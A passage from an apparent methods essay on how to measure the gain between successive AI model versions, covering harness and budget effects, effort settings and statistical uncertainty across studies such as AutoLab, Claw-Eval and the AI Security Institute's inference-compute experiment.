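| Level 1, Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Level 1, Opus 4.7 | 83 | 81 | 84 |
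| Level 2, Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Level 2, Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Level 2, Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |

On the Level 1 questions, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was smaller for more capable models, as predicted. It was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the most capable of the three, gained the most from a harness with a planning stage.

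The gap between tiers also changed with the harness. On Level 1, Opus beat Sonnet by 17 points in ReAct and by 2 in Planner-Actor-Rater. On Level 2, its lead was 3 or 4 points in ReAct and 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater. Sonnet's Level 1 lead over Haiku grew from 20 points in ReAct to 56 in planner-then-executor, because Haiku's score halved. The three models differ in version (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7) as well as size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, but they show how far a gap within one family can move.

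The table leaves out 314 Claude runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface, all of them in the two harnesses with a planning stage. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on Level 2 fell from 28 points to 14, and Sonnet became the least sensitive of the three models on both levels. Counting the runs as wrong penalizes the model for a software fault. But leaving them out may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the record, which probably happened more in long runs on hard questions. The true gap for Opus is probably between the two figures.

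ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of web search and no text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the loop and the tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, but the effect of switching between them still depended on the model. On Level 2, moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.

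Starace also tested whether the harness effects differed between models. He compared a regression in which every model responded to a harness in the same way with one in which the responses could differ. The second fitted much better (p < 0.0001), with or without the faulty runs. Without those runs, each of the three companies' best models led on Level 2 in a different harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor.

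It is hard to guess in advance which harness will suit which model. Starace predicted that the planner-then-executor harness would do best on questions with attached files, where an agreed sequence of steps seemed useful. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported the prediction, and that result disappeared when he removed the faulty runs.

### Settings inside one harness

Two studies can use the same harness and still test models under different conditions, because a harness has settings. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied those settings for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Each of their four tasks provides a specialist scientific model, which the agent has to find and operate by writing code. For example, one uses images of galaxies to estimate their redshift (a measure of how much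 their light has stretched on its way to us), and another predicts how RNA folds.

The experiment varied how much information the agent was given, from the task alone to a complete recipe. It also varied whether the agent reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, and how long it had. Crossing these settings with the three model sizes gave 432 configurations. Each ran five times on every task, for 8,640 runs.

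On the three tasks where the specialist beats the general model, Wiedmann and colleagues scored an agent by how much of the gap between the two it closed. They measured a setting's effect as the difference between its best and worst average scores, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. Information had an effect of 1.9 on the DNA task, 1.5 on redshift and 1.5 on RNA folding, compared with 0.7, 0.2 and 1.3 for model size. These results depend on the range they chose for each setting. The information setting included a complete recipe, which helps a lot, and a wider range of model sizes could have changed the ranking.

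With the complete recipe for the redshift task, every run that finished got the same score as the specialist, whichever of the three models was following it. A researcher who tested only that setting would find no benefit from a model 11 times larger. Without the recipe, most runs failed to beat a trivial guess. A test of two versions should therefore give both the same instructions, and those instructions should leave the model something to work out. More detailed instructions didn't always help. On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions that the general models could answer better alone, the recipe for using the weaker specialist lowered accuracy from about 0.71 to 0.62.

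The effect of a tool can differ between models too. Wiedmann and colleagues gave two models a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the correct one. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while StepFun's Step-3.7-Flash rose from 0.87 to 0.89, so Qwen went from behind to ahead. (The reversal is only suggestive, because Step-3.7-Flash can't run without reasoning and its average covers fewer settings.)

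Firmer prompt instructions to check raised the share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against some reference only from 19 to 22 percent. Adding the scoring tool roughly tripled that share. For this behaviour at least, giving two versions the same tools matters more than giving them the same prompt wording.

This experiment doesn't swap one harness for another, and its Qwen models all belong to one generation, so it can't show how changing the harness would affect the gain from one generation to the next. Like AutoLab and the GAIA study, it supports the general claim that the effect of the surrounding software depends on the model.

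### Predecessors' scores in published tables

Readers can rarely fill in a two-by-two table from published results. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier scores on the nine benchmarks they wanted to use, and found that only two had scores for four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. They then made 21,730 runs of their own, which cost about $40,000.

When a developer launches a model and publishes its predecessor's scores for comparison, it may have rerun the old model in the new harness or copied the scores from the previous launch. A copied score can be far below what the old model would achieve in the new harness. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with a basic setup and 62.2 percent with a better one. A successor that scored 65 percent would be 32 points above the first score but only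 about 3 points above the second.

A new harness can also exaggerate a gain when only the new model uses it. In an invented example, a new model scores 60 percent in a harness shared by every company's models, and 95 percent in one with its developer's own features for managing context. The 95 percent may be a fair measure of the product, but if it were compared with the old model's score in the shared harness, 35 points of the apparent gain would come from the change of harness. Testing whether the developer's features help the new model more than the old one requires running the old model with them too.

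Readers of a launch table should check its notes for the harness used in each column and the date of the predecessor's runs. Without this information, the columns compare two products, each a model with its harness, and attributing the difference in scores to the newer model is a guess.

### Running both versions in two harnesses

The best affordable design is to run both models in a common harness and again in the new model's native harness. These four sets of runs measure the gain from the old model to the new one in each harness, and show how much that gain depends on the harness. If the old model had its own native harness and it still works, a fifth set can run the old model there. Comparing that set with the new model's runs in its native harness measures the change in the product.

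On all 36 AutoLab tasks with three runs each, the four main sets would take 432 runs, compared with 216 for the common harness alone. A team that can't afford this could use the native harness on a random sample of the tasks, provided both versions attempt the same sample. Testing only the new model in the native harness saves money but doesn't measure the interaction.

The researchers should tune both harnesses on separate practice tasks, with similar effort for each version, and stop changing them before seeing the final scores. They should also read some of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one harness for a customer-service benchmark had leaked benchmark data to the agent, and they had to discard its results. A fault like that in a shared harness can mislead everyone who uses it in the same way. If a fault affects only one version, such as an option that the newer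 model rejects, the researchers should repair it and run both versions again.

If the two gains still disagree after that, and by more than chance would explain, what to conclude depends on the pattern:

- If both gains are positive but one is larger, the new model is better in both settings, and the size of the improvement depends on the software. A report should give both numbers.
- If the new model wins only in the native harness, customers who use that harness get a real improvement. The evidence doesn't support a claim that the model is better with other software.
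- If the new model wins only in the common harness, the old model has caught up with the help of newer software. An upgrade may then be unnecessary for customers who can run the old model in the new harness. (A ceiling can produce the same pattern.)
- If the new model wins in one harness and loses in the other, there is no overall generation gain to report. The runs may show why, for example if one version keeps submitting early or can't use a particular tool.

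Averaging the two gains would hide all of this. The average would also depend on which two harnesses the researchers picked, and adding a third could change its sign. Someone choosing a model should go by the results from the harness closest to the one they will use.

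## Matching budgets and effort settings

Two versions run in the same harness can still have unequal chances if one is allowed to do more work on a task. The definition of a generation gain therefore fixes the inference budget, b. But b can be measured in tokens, time or money, and many developers also offer a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Two versions matched on one of these usually differ on the others.

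| What both versions get | Question it answers | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of tokens | Which version does more with the same amount of reading and writing? | A token from a larger model takes more computation and usually costs more |
| The same time | Which version does better by a deadline? | The result depends on how fast the host runs each model |
| The same money | Which version is the better buy? | Prices can change while the model stays the same |
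| The same effort label | What changes for a customer who upgrades and leaves the settings alone? | The developer decides how much thinking a label stands for |

Token counts need care because researchers count tokens in two ways. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, including its reasoning. Total tokens also include what the model reads, and an agent rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. Suppose one agent takes 20 steps and writes 2,000 tokens at each. It writes 40,000 tokens and rereads 380,000. A second agent takes five steps of 8,000 tokens, so it also writes 40,000 but rereads only 80,000. The two agents match on output tokens, but the first uses 420,000 total tokens, 3.5 times as many as the second.

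Budgets and effort settings may not both match, even between models from the same company. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including two sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Its 161 general tasks involve workplace services such as email, calendars and to-do lists. Each model attempted every task three times, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks it passed all three times.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
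|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per run | 114,000 | 142,000 |
| Cost per run | $0.63 | $0.47 |
| Time per run | 189 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Pass^3 | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Cost per task passed three times | $2.67 | $2.06 |

Sonnet used about 25 percent more tokens than Opus but cost 25 percent less and finished in under half the time. A cap of 120,000 tokens would probably cut short more of Sonnet's work, while a cap of two minutes would cut short more of Opus's. (The last row divides the cost of all the runs by the number of tasks passed three times, so it charges a model for its failures too.)

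Equal caps don't ensure equal budget use either. GPT-5.4, for example, stopped early on AutoLab. A study should therefore also report how much of the budget each version used.

### Equal time: DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash

AutoLab matched its models on time, which had a large effect on the comparison between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the much smaller V4 Flash. The two nearly tied overall, at 0.38 and 0.37, but their scores differed widely in some categories.

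| Category | Tasks | V4 Pro | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level software | 15 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 10 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Machine learning | 7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Graphics processors (CUDA) | 4 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

In the last category, agents write code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. V4 Pro scored zero in all 12 of its runs there. Xu and colleagues found that in nine of them it took fewer than ten actions before reaching the two-hour limit, or more than 12 minutes per action on average. They describe these as cases where a very long chain of reasoning used up the time. Making this kind of code fast normally takes many rounds of compiling, timing and revising, and V4 Pro had time for few of them in those nine runs.

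The same problem hurt V4 Pro on the attention kernel, one of the low-level software tasks. Even in its best run, it spent most of its time thinking between commands, took its first timing late, and ran out of time before it could follow up on its promising ideas. It ended with a slower program than the fastest one it had found.

Xu and colleagues used the same API provider for both DeepSeek models, so a difference in provider can't explain the gap, although the provider may have served the larger model more slowly.

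If V4 Pro had matched V4 Flash's 0.24 on the four CUDA tasks, its overall average would have been about 0.41, and its lead would have grown from 0.01 to 0.04. That is still a small advantage for a much larger model. V4 Flash was also ahead on the puzzles, so the time limit is probably not the only reason for the near tie.

Based on the larger model's score of zero, someone who needs CUDA code within two hours should use V4 Flash. That score is nearly useless to a researcher who wants to know whether the larger model can write better CUDA code. Finding out would require more runs with a much longer time limit, or a token cap instead of a time limit.

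### Equal effort labels

Developers give their effort settings names such as low, medium and high, but no common standard defines how many tokens each name stands for. Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at three settings on the same 161 tasks.

| Setting | GPT-5.4, Pass^3 | GPT-5.4, output tokens per run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pass^3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
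| Low | 57.8% | 2,381 | 32.3% | 1,659 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 3,631 | 34.2% | 2,014 |
| High | 60.2% | 5,518 | 55.9% | 4,342 |

Moving from low to high gained Gemini 23.6 points, nearly all of them between medium and high. It also doubled the number of tool calls Gemini made, from about 6 to 12 per run, so the setting changed how much the agent did as well as how long it thought. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its output too, but its three results stayed within 3.7 points of each other, and the best of them came at medium. (Differences that small could be chance.)

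The effort labels also matched poorly between the two companies. Gemini wrote fewer tokens at medium than GPT-5.4 did at low. The gap between the models depends mostly on how much they are allowed to think. With both at medium, GPT-5.4 led by 27 points. Its lead fell to under 6 points when Gemini was set to high, where Gemini wrote about 20 percent more tokens than GPT-5.4 did at medium. But matching on tokens doesn't always close the gap. With GPT-5.4 at low and Gemini at medium, both wrote a little over 2,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 led by about 24 points.

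These two models come from different companies, so the experiment can't show whether a label's meaning changes from one release to the next. It does give researchers a good reason to check, because a developer could train a new model to think twice as long at the "high" setting without renaming it. Customers would see a real improvement, along with longer waits and larger bills, but a researcher who matched only the labels would credit the whole improvement to a better model.

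In their main tests, Ye and colleagues used the highest setting that each model offered. This is a reasonable way to find each product's best performance, but it doesn't equalise budgets or effort. They later ran three newer releases under the same protocol. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points above Opus 4.6, GLM 5.2 scored 8.7 above GLM 5 Turbo, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.7 above GPT-5.4. Changing Gemini's setting made a bigger difference than any of these gains, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was smaller than the differences among GPT-5.4's settings.

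### When the budget decides which version wins

A score at one budget is a single point on a curve of score against budget. Two versions' curves can cross, so which version looks better can depend on the budget. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Token budget per run | Old model | New model | Generation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 24 | 12 | −12 |
| 500,000 | 32 | 28 | −4 |
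| 1 million | 36 | 42 | +6 |
| 2 million | 38 | 54 | +16 |
| 4 million | 38 | 62 | +24 |

The old model starts editing at once, solves the easy tasks quickly and then makes little further progress. The new model reads the files and writes tests first, so it often uses up a small token budget before submitting anything. A study that allowed 250,000 tokens would report that the new model scored 12 points lower than the old one, while a study that allowed 4 million would report that it scored 24 points higher, and both measurements would be correct.

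The result also depends on whether the models are matched on tokens or on cost. Suppose the new model costs twice as much per token. The money that buys 1 million tokens from the old model then buys 500,000 from the new one, and at that budget the old model wins by 36 to 28. With twice as much money, the new model wins by 42 to 38. The curves are the same as before, but the new model needs a larger budget to pull ahead when the models are matched on cost.

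### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured curves like these for real models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran every model on every benchmark under every condition.

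All six models ran in one harness with the same prompts. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five with feedback. Without feedback, the harness replied to every answer with "Your answer has been saved" and a suggestion to refine the answer or try something else. With feedback, the harness reported whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it reported the answer's partial score.) The five benchmarks have 398 tasks in total, so the design required 23,880 runs.

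Three features of the protocol let the models use large budgets:

- Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million total tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier steps with a summary that the model wrote.
- A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. To prevent endless repetition, a separate language model ended the run if it judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

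McFadyen and colleagues set effort to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and allowed all of them up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. The token limit is useful because nobody outside the two companies can say whether Anthropic's "xhigh" is equivalent to OpenAI's "high".

#### The cumulative score curve

The researchers didn't need separate runs for each budget. For run i, let sᵢ be the best score that any of its answers received, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at budget t is

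Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for a model is the average over its N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ(t)

If an agent attempts one task five times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, three runs might succeed, after 400,000, 900,000 and 3 million tokens, and two might fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is then at zero below 400,000 tokens and rises to 20 percent at 400,000, 40 percent at 900,000 and 60 percent at 3 million, where it stays. One set of runs with a large budget therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, but a model told about that cap might have hurried.

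The curve can never go down, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This is fine where software can check the answers, but without feedback it overstates performance, since a real user wouldn't know which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in these runs, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems.

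#### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers then compared scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at their own much higher caps. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap in this study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
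| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are not directly comparable because the budget increases differed greatly. FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold, while TerminalBench's grew by less than half. If TerminalBench scores kept rising at the same rate (on a logarithmic scale) over a tenfold increase, they would gain about 9 points, not far behind FrontierMath's gain. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. HealthBench is the clearest example of more tokens not helping, as scores rose only 0.3 points with a budget more than 600 times larger.

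On SWE-Bench Pro, the models seldom used up the extra tokens. Without feedback, 92 percent of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 8 percent because it ran out of tokens. With feedback, 0.3 percent ran out of tokens. The gain might have been larger if the harness had prompted the models to try something new.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models used the extra tokens largely for more attempts. They needed 12 or 13 answers to get 90 percent of the benefit from resubmitting. The larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the harness reported whether an answer was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but being told an answer is wrong and trying again is still a big advantage over a normal exam.

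On both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the reported spread around the average gain is nearly as large as the gain itself (about 10 and 11 points), so the benefit differed greatly between models. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off at smaller budgets, while the later models' scores generally kept rising as the budget grew. A comparison at 1 million tokens would therefore have missed part of the newer models' advantage.

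Real curves may cross less often than those in the invented example. Among the 15 possible pairings of six models, the newer model scored higher at the largest budget in 14 on TerminalBench and on FrontierMath, and in 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, final score had almost no relationship to release date. There was also a weaker trend for newer models to need fewer tokens before they began to solve tasks. If a new model starts solving tasks with fewer tokens and also finishes higher, a small budget will understate its gain but won't usually reverse it.

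### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model's higher curve could mean that it solves tasks the older one couldn't, that it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or that it succeeds more often on tasks both can do. McFadyen and colleagues separated these with three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model unlocks. To unlock a task, the model has to solve it in at least two separate runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
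- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task it has unlocked. The researchers took the median over successful runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs in which the model solves a task it has unlocked.

They estimated how each measure changed with newer models by fitting a regression for each benchmark. For reach, it is

u = α + β_gen × g + β_pass × π + β_int × g × π + error

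where u is 1 if the model unlocked the task and 0 if it didn't. The release date, g, covers a range of exactly 1 from the oldest model to the newest. The ease of the task, π, is the median success rate of the other models on it, so a higher π means an easier task. Both g and π are measured from their averages. The coefficient β_gen is therefore the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

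The reliability regression has the same form, with the success rate in place of u. The efficiency regression predicts the base-10 logarithm of the token count, with a separate starting level for each task because some tasks take more tokens whichever model attempts them. The researchers also included 71 cybersecurity tasks that ten models had attempted in earlier tests under a similar protocol.

| Benchmark | Reach, β_gen | Efficiency, β_gen | Change in output tokens | Reliability, β_gen |
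|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165 (n.s.) | unclear | +0.605 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +0.488 | −0.599 | 75% fewer | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | −0.174 | 33% fewer | +0.146 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.030 (n.s.) | unclear | +0.223 |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 | 49% fewer | +0.009 (n.s.) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | −0.092 | 19% fewer | +0.102 |

(The token column converts the logarithms into percentages. "N.s." means not statistically significant, so the true value could easily be zero.)

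On an average TerminalBench task, the newest model was about 25 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock the task. This gain in reach was smaller on easier tasks, with an interaction coefficient (β_int) of −0.383. For a task that other models solved 30 points more often than average, the estimated gain falls to 0.248 − 0.383 × 0.3, or about 13 points. For a task that they solved 30 points less often, it rises to about 36. Reach also grew more on harder tasks in FrontierMath and the cybersecurity set. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a new model can't unlock an easy task that the old one had already unlocked.

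McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. The evidence for that ordering is the number of benchmarks on which each measure clearly improved: six of six for reach, five for reliability and four for efficiency. The margin is narrow, and the sizes of the coefficients can't be compared directly because a change in probability and a change in the logarithm of a token count have different units. A 75 percent cut in output tokens on the cybersecurity tasks would matter a great deal to anyone paying for those tokens.

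The regressions also pool Anthropic's and OpenAI's models into one sequence by release date, with no term for the company. A coefficient reflects differences between the companies as well as progress within each, so it isn't a generation gain. The researchers could calculate generation gains directly from their data, since each company has three models in the experiment.

#### Why efficiency on solved tasks can mislead

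Efficiency can only be measured on tasks a model solves, and newer models solve harder tasks. Suppose an old model solves two easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same two with 70,000 tokens each, and also solves two hard ones with 400,000 each. The new model averages 235,000 tokens per solved task, while the old model averages 100,000. The new model appears less than half as efficient, even though it used 30 percent fewer tokens on both tasks that the old model solved.

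Giving each task its own starting level in the regression removes some of this problem. As a further check, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model had unlocked.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Efficiency coefficient, all unlocked tasks | Efficiency coefficient, shared tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | 27 of 71 | −0.599 | −0.396 |
| TerminalBench | 50 of 86 | −0.174 | −0.215 |
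| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | −0.092 | −0.106 |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | −0.294 | −0.204 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | +0.030 (n.s.) | −0.030 (n.s.) |

Counting only shared tasks, newer models still used fewer tokens on the four benchmarks where they had used fewer before. The reduction shrank from 75 to 60 percent on the cybersecurity tasks and grew from 33 to 39 percent on TerminalBench. So the harder tasks that only newer models solved had not made their efficiency gains look much smaller. FrontierMath had only four shared tasks, too few for this check.

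Tasks that every model can solve tend to be easy, so this check provides little evidence about efficiency on hard problems. The researchers also examined whether savings were larger on hard or easy tasks, but the answer depended on the set of tasks, and they gave it little weight. Reliability comparisons also depend on which tasks are included. If a new model solves a very hard task in two out of five runs, it can do more than earlier models could, but including that task lowers its average reliability.

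The measure of efficiency also leaves out failed runs, so a model that solves a task with 50,000 tokens in two runs but uses 10 million in each of three failed runs looks very efficient. A measure that includes failures, such as the cost per task passed three times that Ye and colleagues used, is more useful to anyone paying for the runs.

#### How far the results extend

Six models from two companies are enough to show that budgets can change a comparison, but not to establish how newer models in general use tokens. The researchers used one harness, and another might have produced different curves. The FrontierMath results are the weakest evidence because the study included only 12 problems, all public, and the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

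The study's scores also aren't directly comparable with published ones, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 100 of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro, left out part of Humanity's Last Exam and gave credit for the best of many answers. These choices apply equally to all six models, so comparisons within the study remain fair.

### One long run or several short ones

A researcher can give two versions the same total budget and still treat them differently by dividing it differently. Ten million tokens can cover one long run, or ten runs of 1 million each, with the task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeds. A model gets fresh starts in the short runs but can build on earlier work in the long one.

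McFadyen and colleagues compared spending each benchmark's full budget on one long run with spending it on ten short runs. Averaged over the six models, ten short runs raised the score from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on FrontierMath and from 0.66 to 0.72 on TerminalBench. Newer models tended to benefit less on all five benchmarks, and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

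Dividing the budget into short runs therefore tends to make a newer model's lead look smaller, though the evidence comes from only six models. A report that gives a budget as "10 million tokens per task" should also state the number of runs and how the researchers combined the results.

### Setting the budget for a pair of versions

To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range. In practice, this means giving both versions a cap well above the point where their scores stop rising, and recording how much of the budget each had used when it first succeeded. If the log includes time and cost as well as tokens, the same runs can produce three curves for each version. The cumulative formula works the same way when κ is in seconds or dollars.

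A team may be able to afford large caps only on a random sample of tasks. That sample will at least show whether the curves are still rising at the budget used for the other tasks. The team should also report how many of each version's runs hit the cap. If 30 percent of the new model's runs ran out of tokens and only 2 percent of the old model's did, the measured gain is probably smaller than the real gain.

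Before the main test, researchers should run both versions on a few practice tasks at every effort setting they share and count the output tokens. If the new version produces far more tokens at the same setting, they should report two comparisons, one at the same setting and one at the settings that bring the token counts closest together. The difference between the two results shows how much of the apparent gain is associated with longer thinking.

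Readers often can't check these things in published results. McFadyen and colleagues went through 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, including papers, model announcements and leaderboards. They found no token limit in 69 percent of them, no time limit in 77 percent and no cost limit in 93 percent.

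## Deciding whether a difference is real

Two versions can run in the same harness with the same budget and still get different scores by luck. A measured generation gain has two kinds of uncertainty, and they call for different remedies:

- Run uncertainty is how far the gain would move if researchers repeated the same tasks with the same models.
- Task uncertainty is how far it would move if the benchmark had contained other tasks of the same kind.

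If we claim that Kimi K2.6 beats K2.5 on AutoLab's 36 tasks, the only uncertainty that matters is run uncertainty, which comes from scores varying between repeated runs. If we claim that K2.6 is better at optimising programs, we also have to account for task uncertainty, because the claim covers tasks that nobody has written yet and the result might differ on those. More runs reduce run uncertainty, but substantially reducing task uncertainty requires more tasks.

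### Paired differences

Both versions attempt the same tasks, so the natural unit is the difference on each task. Let dₜ be the new model's average score on task t minus the old model's. Over N tasks, the estimated gain and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) are

Ĝ = (1/N) × Σₜ dₜ

SE(Ĝ) = sd(dₜ) / √N

where sd(dₜ) is the standard deviation of the differences. This standard error covers both kinds of uncertainty, because each dₜ already contains the luck of its own runs. For run uncertainty alone, with K runs per task and per-task standard deviations sₙ and sₒ for the new and old models, the formula is

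SE_run = (1/N) × √[ Σₜ (sₙ² + sₒ²) / K ]

If nothing had really changed, the estimate would land more than two standard errors from zero only about 5 percent of the time.

This calculation is possible only for the leading models in AutoLab, because Xu and colleagues don't report task-by-task scores for the ablation set. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different companies, but they can illustrate the method. Opus leads by an average of 0.18 across the 36 tasks. The differences on single tasks range from 0.71 in its favour, on a task that involves training a language model from scratch, to 0.55 against it, on the signal-processing task in Rust. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.25, so the standard error is 0.25 ÷ √36, or about 0.042. The average lead is more than four standard errors, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.27.

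A researcher who compared the two averages as if they came from separate sets of tasks would get a standard error of 0.067. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other on each task removes much of the variation caused by that shared difficulty.

Run uncertainty contributes only about 0.015 to the total of 0.042, because the components add as squares rather than directly. Going from three runs per task to nine would lower the total only to about 0.041, while using four times as many tasks would halve it. AutoLab's contributors chose tasks from problems they had met in their own work, not at random, so the 0.042 figure depends on treating those problems as typical.

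### When to use a bootstrap over tasks

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The researcher draws 36 tasks at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, and averages their score differences. After doing this 10,000 times, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95 percent of those averages as an interval for the gain. Drawing whole tasks keeps the two versions' scores on each task paired.

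This is worth doing when a few tasks dominate or when the quantity has no simple formula, such as a median or a difference in Best@3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the danger of relying on a single run, after which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. The scoring software reported three decimal places, but without repeated runs there was no way to tell whether any of them were meaningful.

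If tasks come in related groups, such as several bugs from one software project, the researcher should draw whole groups. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

A bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few tasks. Resampling AutoLab's four CUDA tasks can produce only 35 different samples. If the new model won all four tasks, every simulated average would be positive and the interval would exclude zero, even though this would happen by chance one time in 16 if both models were equally likely to win each task.

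Resampling runs instead of tasks measures only the uncertainty from variation between runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheaply comparing a baseline agent with a candidate, repeatedly picks one of the four published outcomes for each task and keeps the tasks fixed. Its error bars therefore apply only to the selected tasks.

### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-Preview, scored from 28.8 to 32.4 percent in the same harness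 with the same settings.

Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding errors on parallel hardware and the way a server groups requests can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

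Setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs can also distort the comparison. DeepSWE-Preview is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained further on coding tasks. In the harness used for that training, it scored 34.4 percent at the recommended temperatures, compared with 23.9 percent for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero, it scored 19.2 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3 percent. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference at temperature zero is about 0.7 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. Researchers should run each version several times at its recommended settings.

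The number of repeats depends on the size of the gain they hope to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5 percent threshold, each version needs about

K = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

complete runs of the benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation of the overall score from one run to the next. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the runs. With σ at 1.5 points, a typical value in these experiments, the formula gives 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. Those match the results of Bjarnason and colleagues' own power analysis, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports them.

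Few benchmarks require anything close to that. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, and many published scores come from a single run. When each model is run only once, a two-point improvement over a predecessor is well within the difference that two runs of the same model can produce.

### AutoLab's four generation pairs

Xu and colleagues report the standard deviation of each leading model's three runs on a task, averaged over tasks. They don't report it for the older models. If the older version varied as much as the newer one, run-to-run variation makes the gain uncertain by about s × √(2/108), where s is the averaged standard deviation and 108 is the number of runs per model.

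| Pair | Older, Avg@3 | Newer, Avg@3 | Gain | Spread, s | Run standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
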